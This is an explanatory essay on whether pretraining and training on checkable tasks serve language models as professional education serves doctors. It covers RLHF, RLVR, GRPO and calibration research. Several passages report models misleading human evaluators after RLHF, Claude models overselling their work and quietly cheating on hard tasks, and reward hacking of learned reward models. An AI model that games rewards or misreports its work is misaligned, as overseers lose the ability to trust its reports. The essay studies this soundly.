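# Pretraining and training on checkable tasks as the AI counterpart to professional education

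## What is the comparison with professional education meant to show?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers turn such a program into an assistant like ChatGPT or Claude in several stages of training, at least one of which moves the model towards answers that people rate highly. People cannot always tell a right answer from a convincing one, so there is a long-running worry that training on their ratings may make a model more convincing without making it better at the work.

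The comparison with professional education is a reply to that worry. Doctors and engineers also depend on satisfying people who cannot check their work, yet most of them do the job properly. If that is because they first learned their trade on problems with right answers, then it matters a lot whether language models go through similar training.

### Clients who cannot check

The worry has some experimental support. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known way of training on people's preferences. Approval rose by 14.3% on programming tasks, and by 9.4% or 6.0% on question answering, depending on the reward used in training. Correctness barely changed, and the evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers as right. Wen and colleagues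 also trained models on a reward that represented what they actually wanted from the task. Those models became more correct and misled people far less often. In these experiments at least, the problem came from what the reward measured rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes a more recent version of the complaint in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). Working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, he found that they oversold their work, played down problems and declared large tasks finished when they plainly were not. He calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that it comes mainly from the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. He would consider a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest, though he warns against relying too much on that analogy. This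 is one expert user's account of a kind of use he himself describes as untypical, and he put the chance of the behaviour being greatly reduced within a year at about 70%. Still, it matters that he saw it mostly on difficult tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check.

An obvious objection to all this is that it proves too much. The objection appears in the comments under *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023). The essay warns against handing research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, to an AI when the people handing it over do not understand the problem themselves. Jonathan Paulson replied that people successfully hand over mental work all the time, and that "this describes most white-collar jobs". He thought this works because being confident that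 a job is done right is very often easier than doing it, and gave the example of Tim Cook, who could not do all the thinking that goes into an iPhone. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, added that non-experts work productively with experts all the time.

johnswentworth did not think that easy checking was what usually made these arrangements work. In most of the successful cases, he replied, the buyer could have done the job personally, or wanted only to keep up appearances, or was buying something fairly standard. When a lay buyer needs something bespoke he expects trouble, if mostly of a mild sort. His uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to write a small app for keeping track of customers and got a mess. Another commenter objected that nobody needs to know how to code to notice that an app is slow. True, he said, and the uncle had noticed.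 What the uncle could not do was tell a competent developer from an incompetent one, and he could not afford to pay for one whole app after another until he found out.

In the same reply, johnswentworth wrote that patients are "notoriously easily fooled by placebos", but that other doctors have at least a vague idea of what should work. He hedged this claim ("to some extent"), but it implies that if medicine is mostly sound, patients' judgments explain rather little of that, and doctors' partial ability to judge one another explains more.

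The reply to the white-collar argument is that professionals learn to do their jobs before their clients' satisfaction affects their income. In medicine, people who can partly tell good practice from bad set and mark the exams and supervise trainees on the ward. Patients may later reward a pleasant manner or an unnecessary prescription, but doctors did not learn to read X-rays from patients' approval. As an account of people, this is only plausible, because how well exam results predict later practice is an empirical question.

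A doctor's education also depends partly on approval. Exam answers can be checked against a key, but supervision relies on the opinion of a senior colleague, who can usually tell whether the work is good. Only the exams might have a clean counterpart in AI.

### One task through four stages

Whether models have such a part depends on how developers train them. A dose calculation can serve as an example. A child weighs 18 kilograms and needs 15 milligrams of a medicine per kilogram, and the syrup contains 120 milligrams in every 5 millilitres. How many millilitres should the child get? The child needs 18 × 15 = 270 milligrams, which is 2.25 times 120, so the answer is 2.25 × 5 = 11.25 millilitres. Someone who stops a step early will answer 2.25 millilitres, a fifth of the proper dose.

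In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. At every point the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next. Some of the text will be nursing handbooks and worksheets with dose problems, and a model that has learned some of the arithmetic will predict the figures in them better. This stage produces the base model. Given the syrup question, the base model may produce the answer or another worksheet question, since documents of this kind continue in both ways.

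Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example answers that the model should imitate. For example, a pharmacist might write out the three steps and the result. According to the developers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the only difference from pretraining is that the model takes the question as given and learns to predict just the answer. After this stage, the model will normally answer the syrup question instead of extending the worksheet.

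In preference training, the model produces two answers and a person picks the better one, so nobody has to write an ideal answer. Suppose the first answer is warm, neatly laid out and ends in 2.25 millilitres, while the second is curt but ends in the correct figure, 11.25. A rater who does the sum will pick the second, but a rater in a hurry may not. In RLHF, these choices train a separate network, the reward model, which *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls "a surrogate for human feedback". Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the choices directly. Preference training relies on people because, as Nathan Lambert points out in the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, they can easily judge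 many things that are hard to write down as an exact reward, such as which of two backflips is better.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with a program called the verifier. The developer supplies the syrup question and, separately, the correct answer, 11.25. The model writes many attempts, the verifier compares each final figure with 11.25, and training makes the matching attempts more probable. The warm answer that ends in 2.25 gets no reward. A person still chooses the question and writes the answer key, but nobody reads the attempts to decide which is nicer.

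These stages differ a lot in age and in how much computing power they use. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) that at the start of 2025 every lab used roughly the same recipe of pretraining, SFT and RLHF, and that RLVR joined it that year as a major new stage. He says SFT and RLHF need little computing power, whereas RLVR allows much longer runs and took up computing power that the labs had meant for pretraining. Raschka (2025) gives a similar chronology in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, with RLHF as the focus of 2022 and RLVR that of 2025, and still counts pretraining as the foundation for everything else. The industry therefore trained its models to satisfy raters before it trained them at scale on exercises with an answer key, which is the reverse of the order in medical school.

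### Karpathy's textbook

The best-known version of the comparison with schooling is also Karpathy's, from a post earlier in 2025 that the blog Limboy reproduces. He wrote that any textbook contains three kinds of material. The exposition gives background knowledge, and reading it corresponds to pretraining. The worked problems show how an expert reaches a solution, and correspond to SFT. The practice problems at the end of the chapter correspond to reinforcement learning. They usually come with the final answer but not the solution, so the student has to try things until something works. Models had by then been trained on plenty of exposition and worked examples, but practice was still "a nascent, emerging frontier". By his own account, that had changed by December.

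Practice of this kind suits only some tasks. In a November 2025 passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy says that the model must be able to start afresh after each attempt and make a great many attempts, and that something must be able to reward the result. The syrup question easily meets these conditions, but breaking bad news to the child's parents, which a doctor also has to learn, does not.

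No part of the textbook corresponds to preference training, which Karpathy had discussed the year before in *RLHF is just barely RL*. He dismissed the reward model there as "just a vibe check". In the passage that Willison (2024) highlighted, he said it gives high scores to "the kinds of assistant responses that human raters statistically seem ...", which is only a proxy for solving the problem. His example was AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go after training on a reward for winning. He imagined its makers instead showing people pairs of board positions, asking which they liked better, and training a reward model on some 100,000 of these choices. The choices could mislead, because people might prefer positions that are less likely to win. Worse, the program would soon find odd positions that the reward model scored very highly even though they were bad. Language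 models exploit their reward models in the same way and may end up answering all sorts of questions with "the" repeated over and over, so developers have to stop RLHF after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

He did not conclude that preference training is useless. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but could pick a good one out of several, so a model can learn things from their choices that they could not have demonstrated. Paulson makes the same argument on a larger scale about white-collar work. The argument holds when the rater can tell which answer is better, which for the syrup question requires doing the sum.

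Karpathy's textbook comparison is between kinds of training material, and it should not be extended to the learners. In his review of the year, he argues that language models are very different from animals, including humans, above all in what training optimises them for. He says their abilities are jagged as a result, brilliant close to the tasks that a program can check and sometimes childish elsewhere. He also expects the labs to produce something like a generally capable college student, whom other companies will then turn into a working professional by supplying private data and feedback from the job. On that picture, a model fresh from the lab has had the lectures and problem sets but not yet the residency. Karpathy is too confident when he calls verifiable rewards "non-gameable". Greenblatt found that on very difficult tasks in long autonomous runs, models quite commonly cheated and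 did not say so in their output.

### Three claims, which can come apart

Someone who answers the critics by pointing to pretraining and RLVR is making three claims at once:

1. The training signal in these stages does not pass through anyone's approval.
2. That signal produces the skill.
3. The skill persists once approval also shapes the model.

The first claim looks almost true by definition, since the verifier only compares a figure with 11.25 and charm can't affect the result. But that isn't enough to establish the others. People wrote the text that the base model learned from, often hoping to be liked, and people also choose the exercises and write the answer keys. How much their approval influences the model in these ways depends on the details of each stage.

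Even if no rater influences the training signal, the signal might teach the model very little. Perhaps the base model could already work out the dose in one attempt out of twenty, and RLVR only made it do so reliably. Researchers call this elicitation, to distinguish it from teaching a new ability. Similarly, a medical student who knew the whole syllabus on arrival would pass the final exam, but the exam would not be the source of that knowledge. The comparison could still hold, because the skill may have come from pretraining, which also has no rater, but a different stage of training would then correspond to medical school.

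Critics care most about the claim about persistence. Suppose the model has correctly answered 11.25 millilitres, and the parent replies, "My sister is a nurse and she says 2.25." A model can get the arithmetic right and still give way, just as a doctor can know that an antibiotic will not help and still prescribe it to a patient who insists. Schooling explains why the doctor knows better, but it does not by itself explain why most doctors usually act on what they know. They may do so largely because they fear colleagues, the licensing board and the courts, and those pressures continue long after graduation. In a language model, the different pressures all shape a single set of parameters. Karpathy lists them together: imitating human text, collecting rewards on maths puzzles, and winning a user's upvote on LM Arena, a public site where people vote for the answer they prefer.

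## Does anyone's approval enter next-token prediction?

During pretraining the model writes nothing, so there is no answer for anyone to like or dislike. It only assigns probabilities to the tokens of documents that already exist. The penalty, or loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, added up over the whole text:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | text so far)

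*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, describes the probability of a text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Taking logarithms turns this product into the sum used in the loss, so lowering the loss means making real documents more probable under the model.

Suppose a worksheet contains "17 × 24 =" and continues with "408", which for simplicity counts as one token. A model that gave 408 a probability of 0.9 has a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.303 nats, about 22 times as much. There are too many possible sums to memorise, so a model can lower its loss further by learning some arithmetic. Nobody's taste affects the loss. Whoever wrote the worksheet may have wanted a good mark, but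 that doesn't change the product of 17 and 24.

Suppose the text so far is "Your poem is", and 80% of such texts continue with praise. If the model gives praise a probability of q, its average loss is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q). This is 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.500 at q = 0.8 and 0.929 at q = 0.99, with the minimum at q = 0.8. The loss does not depend on the poem's quality. No one approves the model's output here either, but most of the people who wrote these texts praised the poem to be nice, and the model learns to predict that praise.

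Real documents usually provide more context. If the poem appears above the comment, and better poems get somewhat more praise, then the best prediction depends somewhat on the poem's quality. If the comment comes in a rejection letter from a magazine, the probability of praise should drop a lot. The model has to infer who is talking to whom, but it has to infer how good the poem is only to the extent that quality changes what people write. So pretraining doesn't depend on anyone approving of the model's output, but people's approval does enter through the text it learns from.

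### Why the loss favours honest probabilities

Raising the probability of praise from 0.8 to 0.99 in the poem example nearly doubled the average loss, although praise was the model's best guess in both cases. Overstating or understating a probability increases the average loss. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and the same test works for a language model's answers.

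Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a short derivation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It considers the group of texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. The model puts a total probability m on this group, which makes up a share t of real text. If the model's probabilities for the group are multiplied by a factor s, and all probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is m − t. For example, if the model puts 70% on the group and the true share is 60%, the slope is 0.1, so slightly reducing those probabilities would lower the loss. Training that can make such simple adjustments should keep making them until m equals t.

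In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) extend the argument to the meaning of whole answers. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, so they add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying Paris. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no rescaling of its confidence could lower the loss. Applying this result to pretrained models requires the fairly mild assumption that pretraining leaves no such easy gains. The mechanism also requires the model to have some internal estimate, before its first word, of which answers it is likely to give and how often.

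The measurements mostly agree with this, though the early ones did not. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested whether the question-answering probabilities of three models, including GPT-2, were well calibrated, and concluded fairly emphatically that they were not. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reported good calibration for models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, with the larger ones doing better. Good calibration required showing the models lettered options before they chose, and replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and clearly less so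 afterwards.

In the larger recent test, Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the biggest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on maths and factual questions, using base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to act as assistants. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. When base models reasoned step by step, they became underconfident on maths. The most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the 50 attempts produced it.

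In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and found that the instruction-tuned models tended to be overconfident. They measured calibration error by sorting predictions into ten bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, so zero is perfect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the base models had calibration errors between 0.04 and 0.10, while the instruction-tuned versions, used in the normal chat format, had errors between 0.11 and 0.42. The instruction-tuned versions also answered more questions correctly. The smaller Gemma model, for example, went from 49% to 58% correct while its calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

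Approval may explain part of this overconfidence, but other kinds of training can produce it too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work which found that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are right. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that the version trained on preferences with DPO was much worse calibrated than the base and SFT versions, which also seems to support the approval explanation. However, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that SFT alone visibly produces overconfidence on MMLU. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLVR either. Kalai and colleagues point out that any test that gives one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know" makes guessing the best policy, even without a rater who prefers confident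 answers.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), however, compares the randomness of a model's own writing with its loss on human text, and on that measure instruction tuning seems to reduce the error in most model families, with Llama 3 as the exception. Later training also does not necessarily destroy the base model's calibration. Kadavath and colleagues made their RLHF models fairly well calibrated again on several tests with a single temperature adjustment, which flattens all of a model's probabilities by the same rule.

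Base models are better calibrated in the probabilities they assign than in the confidence they express in writing. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked base models to state their confidence as a percentage, the calibration error was between 0.17 and 0.52. The instruction-tuned versions did worse.

The derivation shows only that the model's probabilities come to match the text. In an exam paper printed with its answers, those answers are nearly always correct, which is why MMLU works as a test. But if praise follows "Your poem is" 80% of the time in the text, a perfectly calibrated model gives praise an 80% probability there, whether or not the poems deserve it.

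Even a calibrated model can make many errors. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model that has not retained the right one can only produce a plausible one. These statistics are enough to explain why a base model invents a birthday, without assuming that it is trying to satisfy whoever asked.

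### Where people's approval gets in

The most obvious way for approval to enter next-token prediction is through the training text. A lot of what people write is meant to please its reader, such as references for former employees, thank-you notes, replies to a stranger's holiday photos and product descriptions. The loss has no term for the writer's motives and treats all of this the same way as a table of logarithms. Researchers have measured how far base models side with a user, and this report later covers the evidence on when models learn to please.

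Approval also enters through the choice of documents. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues wanted better text than an unfiltered web crawl would provide, but checking pages by hand would have been too expensive. They instead collected pages linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit that had at least 3 karma, Reddit's score of votes. This yielded 45 million links and, after cleaning, slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They treated the votes as a rough sign that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

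Approval therefore played a part in training a famous base model, because people's upvotes helped determine which pages it was trained on. It was a weak form of approval, since a link needed only three points and often led to an article whose author had never thought about Reddit. The filter changes the mix of documents by dropping dull but correct pages that nobody shares and keeping funny ones. The model still has to predict every token in the remaining pages, including the dull ones.

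Timing also matters. In RLHF, the scores depend on what the model writes, so a stylistic trick that wins undeserved points will become more common. The Reddit users voted before GPT-2 existed, so nothing it wrote in training could affect their votes, and it could not learn from them what would mislead the voters.

The same reasoning applies to automatic filters, which score web pages for quality and keep the best. Their effect depends on how their designers define quality. A filter modelled on textbooks will favour explanations, while one modelled on popular forum answers will favour writing like the answers users voted for. In either case, the filter only selects among existing pages. AI companies publish little about how they choose their data, so it is hard to say how much popularity affects what the newest models are trained on.

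Text written by AI assistants is a more serious complication, because it partly restores the missing loop. An assistant that has had preference training writes in ways that raters liked. Its users post some of what it writes, presumably more often the answers that pleased them, and a later base model learns to predict those pages. Developers also deliberately generate training text with models. No rater has judged the later model's own output, but the text it learns to predict was shaped by raters' preferences. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention a 2023 analysis that named synthetic data (text produced by models) as one of the main causes of poor calibration. This suggests that later models can pick up such habits from the text, although it does not show how much of this happens in pretraining.

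### Popular falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) provided the clearest early evidence that models trained to predict text copy people's errors. Their test, *TruthfulQA*, has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and politics that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception. One might ask, for example, whether cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although size helped in most other language tasks. Lin and colleagues thought this would be expected if the models had learned the false answers from their training text.

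Where what people write differs from what is true, a model gets a lower loss by predicting what people write. Popular falsehoods and flattery both cause this problem, although someone who repeats a myth, unlike a flatterer, usually believes it.

The model may still have learned the right answer as well as the myth. Kadavath and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, but showed their models the answer options before asking for a choice. In that format, their larger models did no worse than the smaller ones, and their largest models' probabilities were well calibrated. One plausible explanation is that lettered options make the question resemble an exam, where the right answer usually follows, rather than a forum, where the myth often does. The comparison isn't clean, because Lin and colleagues tested different models. Still, it suggests that a base model can have the right answer available but give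 the wrong one because the wrong one is more typical of that kind of text.

Later training, including training on approval, corrected many of these errors. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits the stages after pretraining with better results on measures of factuality. Kalai and colleagues list both RLHF and DPO among the methods that have reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. These results count against the view that preference training corrupts a model that pretraining had made honest. Raters who know that a claim is a myth will mark it down, and their approval then carries information that the average web page lacks.

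The newer models have a different weakness on the same questions, in that their confidence does not match their accuracy well. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports calibration errors between 0.30 and 0.47 on TruthfulQA for six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. A correction that used the pretrained model as a guide reduced this to between 0.05 and 0.25.

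### Can a predictor do better than the people it predicts?

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model trained to predict text can be better than the people who wrote it, even if the text is full of mistakes and politeness. His simplest example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. Whoever wrote the page only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but predicting the factors from the product requires factorising it, which is far harder for large numbers. Similarly, scientists writing the results section of a paper only have to record what happened in their experiment, not predict it.

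He makes the same point about errors. An actress who can predict exactly which mistakes you will make, and acts them out on stage, need not be as error-prone as you are. If anything, she has to know both the right answer and how you would miss it. In the poem example, a model that predicts flattery well might also be able to identify bad poems, at least if that helps it predict who will praise them and in what words. TruthfulQA with visible options seems to be a small example of this.

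One commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected to Yudkowsky's remark that the training task is harder than being a human. The commenter argued that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that doing so perfectly would be unboundedly hard too, so Yudkowsky was comparing perfect performance on one task with ordinary performance on the other. Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant that comparison and was answering people who say that training on human text cannot produce abilities beyond those of humans. Another commenter saw no reason to believe that real models, with limited size and data, would ever predict well enough for this to matter.

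Yudkowsky is right about the narrow claim that the training target has no ceiling at human level, since the loss keeps falling as predictions improve beyond what the people who wrote the text could have managed. But this does not show how capable a given model will become, and GPT models do not in fact factorise large numbers while predicting text. As a later reviewer complained, the title also goes further than the argument supports, because it is about what GPTs are, while the examples concern only what their training rewards. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes much the same distinction.

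Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the question with chess in *Transcendence*. They took about a billion games from the public site Lichess and trained small models to predict the written moves character by character. Training included no board, rules or reward for winning. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and the other two had limits of 1300 and 1500. Each then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above any player in their training data. The model with the limit of 1500 did not outperform its players.

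The gain depended on how the researchers drew moves from the model. Suppose that in some position the players find the best move 60% of the time and otherwise make one of four blunders, each 10% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly and samples from them also plays the best move 60% of the time, so it's exactly as good as the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, such a model can't outscore the best player it learned from, because its expected score is the average of the players' scores.

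Sampling at a lower temperature sharpens the probabilities. The usual method is to raise each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescale. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, so 0.6 becomes 0.36 and each 0.1 becomes 0.01. After rescaling, the best move has a probability of 0.36/0.40, or 90%. At a temperature close to zero, the model almost always plays it. In effect, the players take a majority vote on every move, which removes blunders that only a few of them would make.

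In the experiment, lowering the temperature helped a lot in a few positions and hardly at all in most. For the model limited to players rated 1000, going from a temperature of 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%.

A majority vote only helps if people make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why the model with the 1500 limit gained nothing. A player rated 1000 may play roughly like a 1500 player with many random blunders added, but the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player isn't just blunders. The moves in that model's training games also varied less, as far as they could measure in common positions. They add that removing noise doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond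 human experts, and a chess rating of 1500 is far below expert play.

Chess players also have a reason to make good moves, since bad ones lose games. Their errors scatter around moves meant to win. Most people who commented on the poem leaned the same way, so their comments don't scatter around its true merit. If 80% of the training texts praise the poem, the model praises it 94% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and every time at a temperature close to zero.

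## How does training on checkable tasks work, and where do people's judgements still enter?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting praise wherever people give it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead rewards a model only for answers that pass a program's check. People still decide what the program checks, and the program can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.

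### Eight attempts at one question

For the syrup question, whose answer is 11.25 millilitres, the training step begins with the question as a prompt. The model answers it several times, say eight, picking its tokens partly at random so that the attempts differ. The verifier compares the final figure from each attempt with the answer key. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the answer is equivalent to the key and 0 otherwise. If two of the eight attempts end in 11.25, those two receive a reward of 1 and the other six receive 0.

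The procedure now has to turn these ones and zeros into a decision about which attempts to favour, and how strongly. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its maths model DeepSeekMath. It gives each attempt a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

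The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, so a right attempt lies 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance, √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8) = 0.433. Each right attempt therefore gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) calculates the standard deviation this way, dividing by the group size, here 8. Dividing by one less, here 7, is also common in statistics and would give +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice of divisor among the factors that affect the estimate, along with the group's size and how much its rewards vary.

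The last part of the step changes the model's parameters. Every token in a right attempt gets the advantage of +1.73, and the change makes those tokens more probable in the same context and tokens in the wrong attempts less probable. The procedure gives no extra credit for moving a probability beyond a set ratio in one step, and it usually adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy. The slightly changed model then gets new questions.

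Because the mean is subtracted, an attempt counts as good or bad only in comparison with the model's other attempts at the same question. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. (Programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) A model that solves the syrup question in one attempt out of twenty will get no right answer in about 66% of its groups of eight, since 0.95⁸ = 0.66. If it solves a harder question once in a thousand attempts, it will learn nothing from over 99% of its groups.

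Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, had this problem with Q, a terse programming language for financial databases that is rare in public code. Even after extra pretraining on Q, their model solved none of the test problems. After ordinary GRPO, it wrote valid Q 89% of the time but solved only 5% of the problems. When they put solved examples before some of the training questions and gradually withdrew them, the share solved rose to 26%. The examples presumably led to some successful attempts early on, which training could then reinforce.

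If only one of the model's eight attempts at a hard question is right, that attempt gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions where nearly all the attempts are right or nearly all are wrong. A rare success on a hard question therefore has a lot of influence on training, which is good if the attempt really is correct.

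### From Tulu 3 to DeepSeek-R1

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training assistants. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model in the usual RLHF set-up with a function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Other researchers had already done this for maths alone. *Tulu 3* applied it to about 30,000 prompts, including school maths, harder maths and instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

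The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter version improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a test of school maths, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH test. Its average over all the tests rose by less than half a point. The 70-billion-parameter version did not improve on GSM8K, probably because it already scored 93.5%. The team also tried adding a preference-trained reward model's scores to the verifier's reward. The verifier alone gave better results on GSM8K, and the extra scores seemed mostly to add noise.

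*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then tried the method at a much larger scale. DeepSeek's researchers took a base model, skipped SFT, and trained it with reinforcement learning on maths, programming and logic problems to produce R1-Zero. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places.

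On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American school maths competition, R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking its most common answer over several attempts raised the score to 86.7%, and both figures are well above the average for human competitors. The model's answers also grew longer, and it increasingly rechecked its steps and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this in the reinforcement learning stage. It may have learned these habits during that stage or already had them from pretraining.

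The researchers kept learned reward models away from the reasoning tasks because they had observed that such models were open to reward hacking in long training runs, meaning that the language model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Karpathy had complained about this weakness in RLHF, and here developers cite it as a reason for using an answer key and software tests instead.

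R1-Zero was good at maths but not a good assistant. Its reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, and it did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore used people's preferences in training the finished model, R1. The researchers started with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. They added a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier to read. In the last round of reinforcement learning, they also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found that longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking.

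R1's main training sequence is fairly close to that of professional education, with a lot of checked practice followed by a smaller amount of training in how to deal with people. In Tulu 3, preference training came before RLVR, so using RLVR does not guarantee that checked practice comes first. RLVR has since become a standard part of the training that follows pretraining, according to Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

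### Can raters reward what they do not recognise?

A more ambitious argument for taking approval out of the reward is that approval limits how good a model can get. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, object to rewards based on what they call "human prejudgement", where an expert judges what the system proposes before anyone has seen the consequences. If the system finds a better strategy that the expert does not appreciate, the strategy gets a low score and training makes it rarer. The system therefore can't go far beyond what its raters can recognise.

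They want "grounded" rewards instead, which come from the results of an action. Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language. It began with around 100,000 proofs based on human work, then generated a hundred million more while interacting with a program that checks proofs. The checker accepts any proof in which every step follows, even an unusual one that a human rater might find puzzling and mark down.

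Karpathy's example of a poem about paperclips suggests that raters can lead a model somewhat beyond their own ability. But the argument is right about the limit, since they can't lead it to answers that look wrong to them.

A reward can be grounded and still measure approval rather than correctness. Silver and Sutton's list of possible grounded signals includes accuracy and exam results, but also sales, visits and likes. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good gives a grounded reward, while an expert who judges only the recipe gives a prejudgement. By this standard, a patient's delight with an unnecessary antibiotic is also a grounded signal. Silver and Sutton propose to combine several signals according to the user's goal, and to adjust the combination when users are dissatisfied. They acknowledge that this can be described as making user feedback the top-level goal. A forum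 reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, strongly disputes their view that it is straightforward to make such agents do what people want.

RLVR with an answer key is also less grounded in real outcomes than it may seem. Silver and Sutton warn that a system trained to match experts' answers may learn the experts' mistakes. A thousand years ago, they write, it might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and 300 years ago in Newtonian ones. Suppose that the 15 milligrams per kilogram in the syrup question were too much for a child. The verifier would still reward 11.25 millilitres, because it checks the arithmetic and not whether the dose is safe. A grounded reward would have to be based on what happened to the child, and nobody could collect millions of such outcomes.

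### The decisions behind a verifier

People first decide which tasks to train on. The Tulu team chose maths and simple instructions because these were fairly easy to check, and left more complicated verifiers for later. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on maths, programming and logic, and gives that choice as the reason the model was weak at writing. The choice of tasks affects what a model becomes good at, even though people don't make it by judging the model's answers. A hospital, by contrast, also has to train its doctors in work that a computer can't mark.

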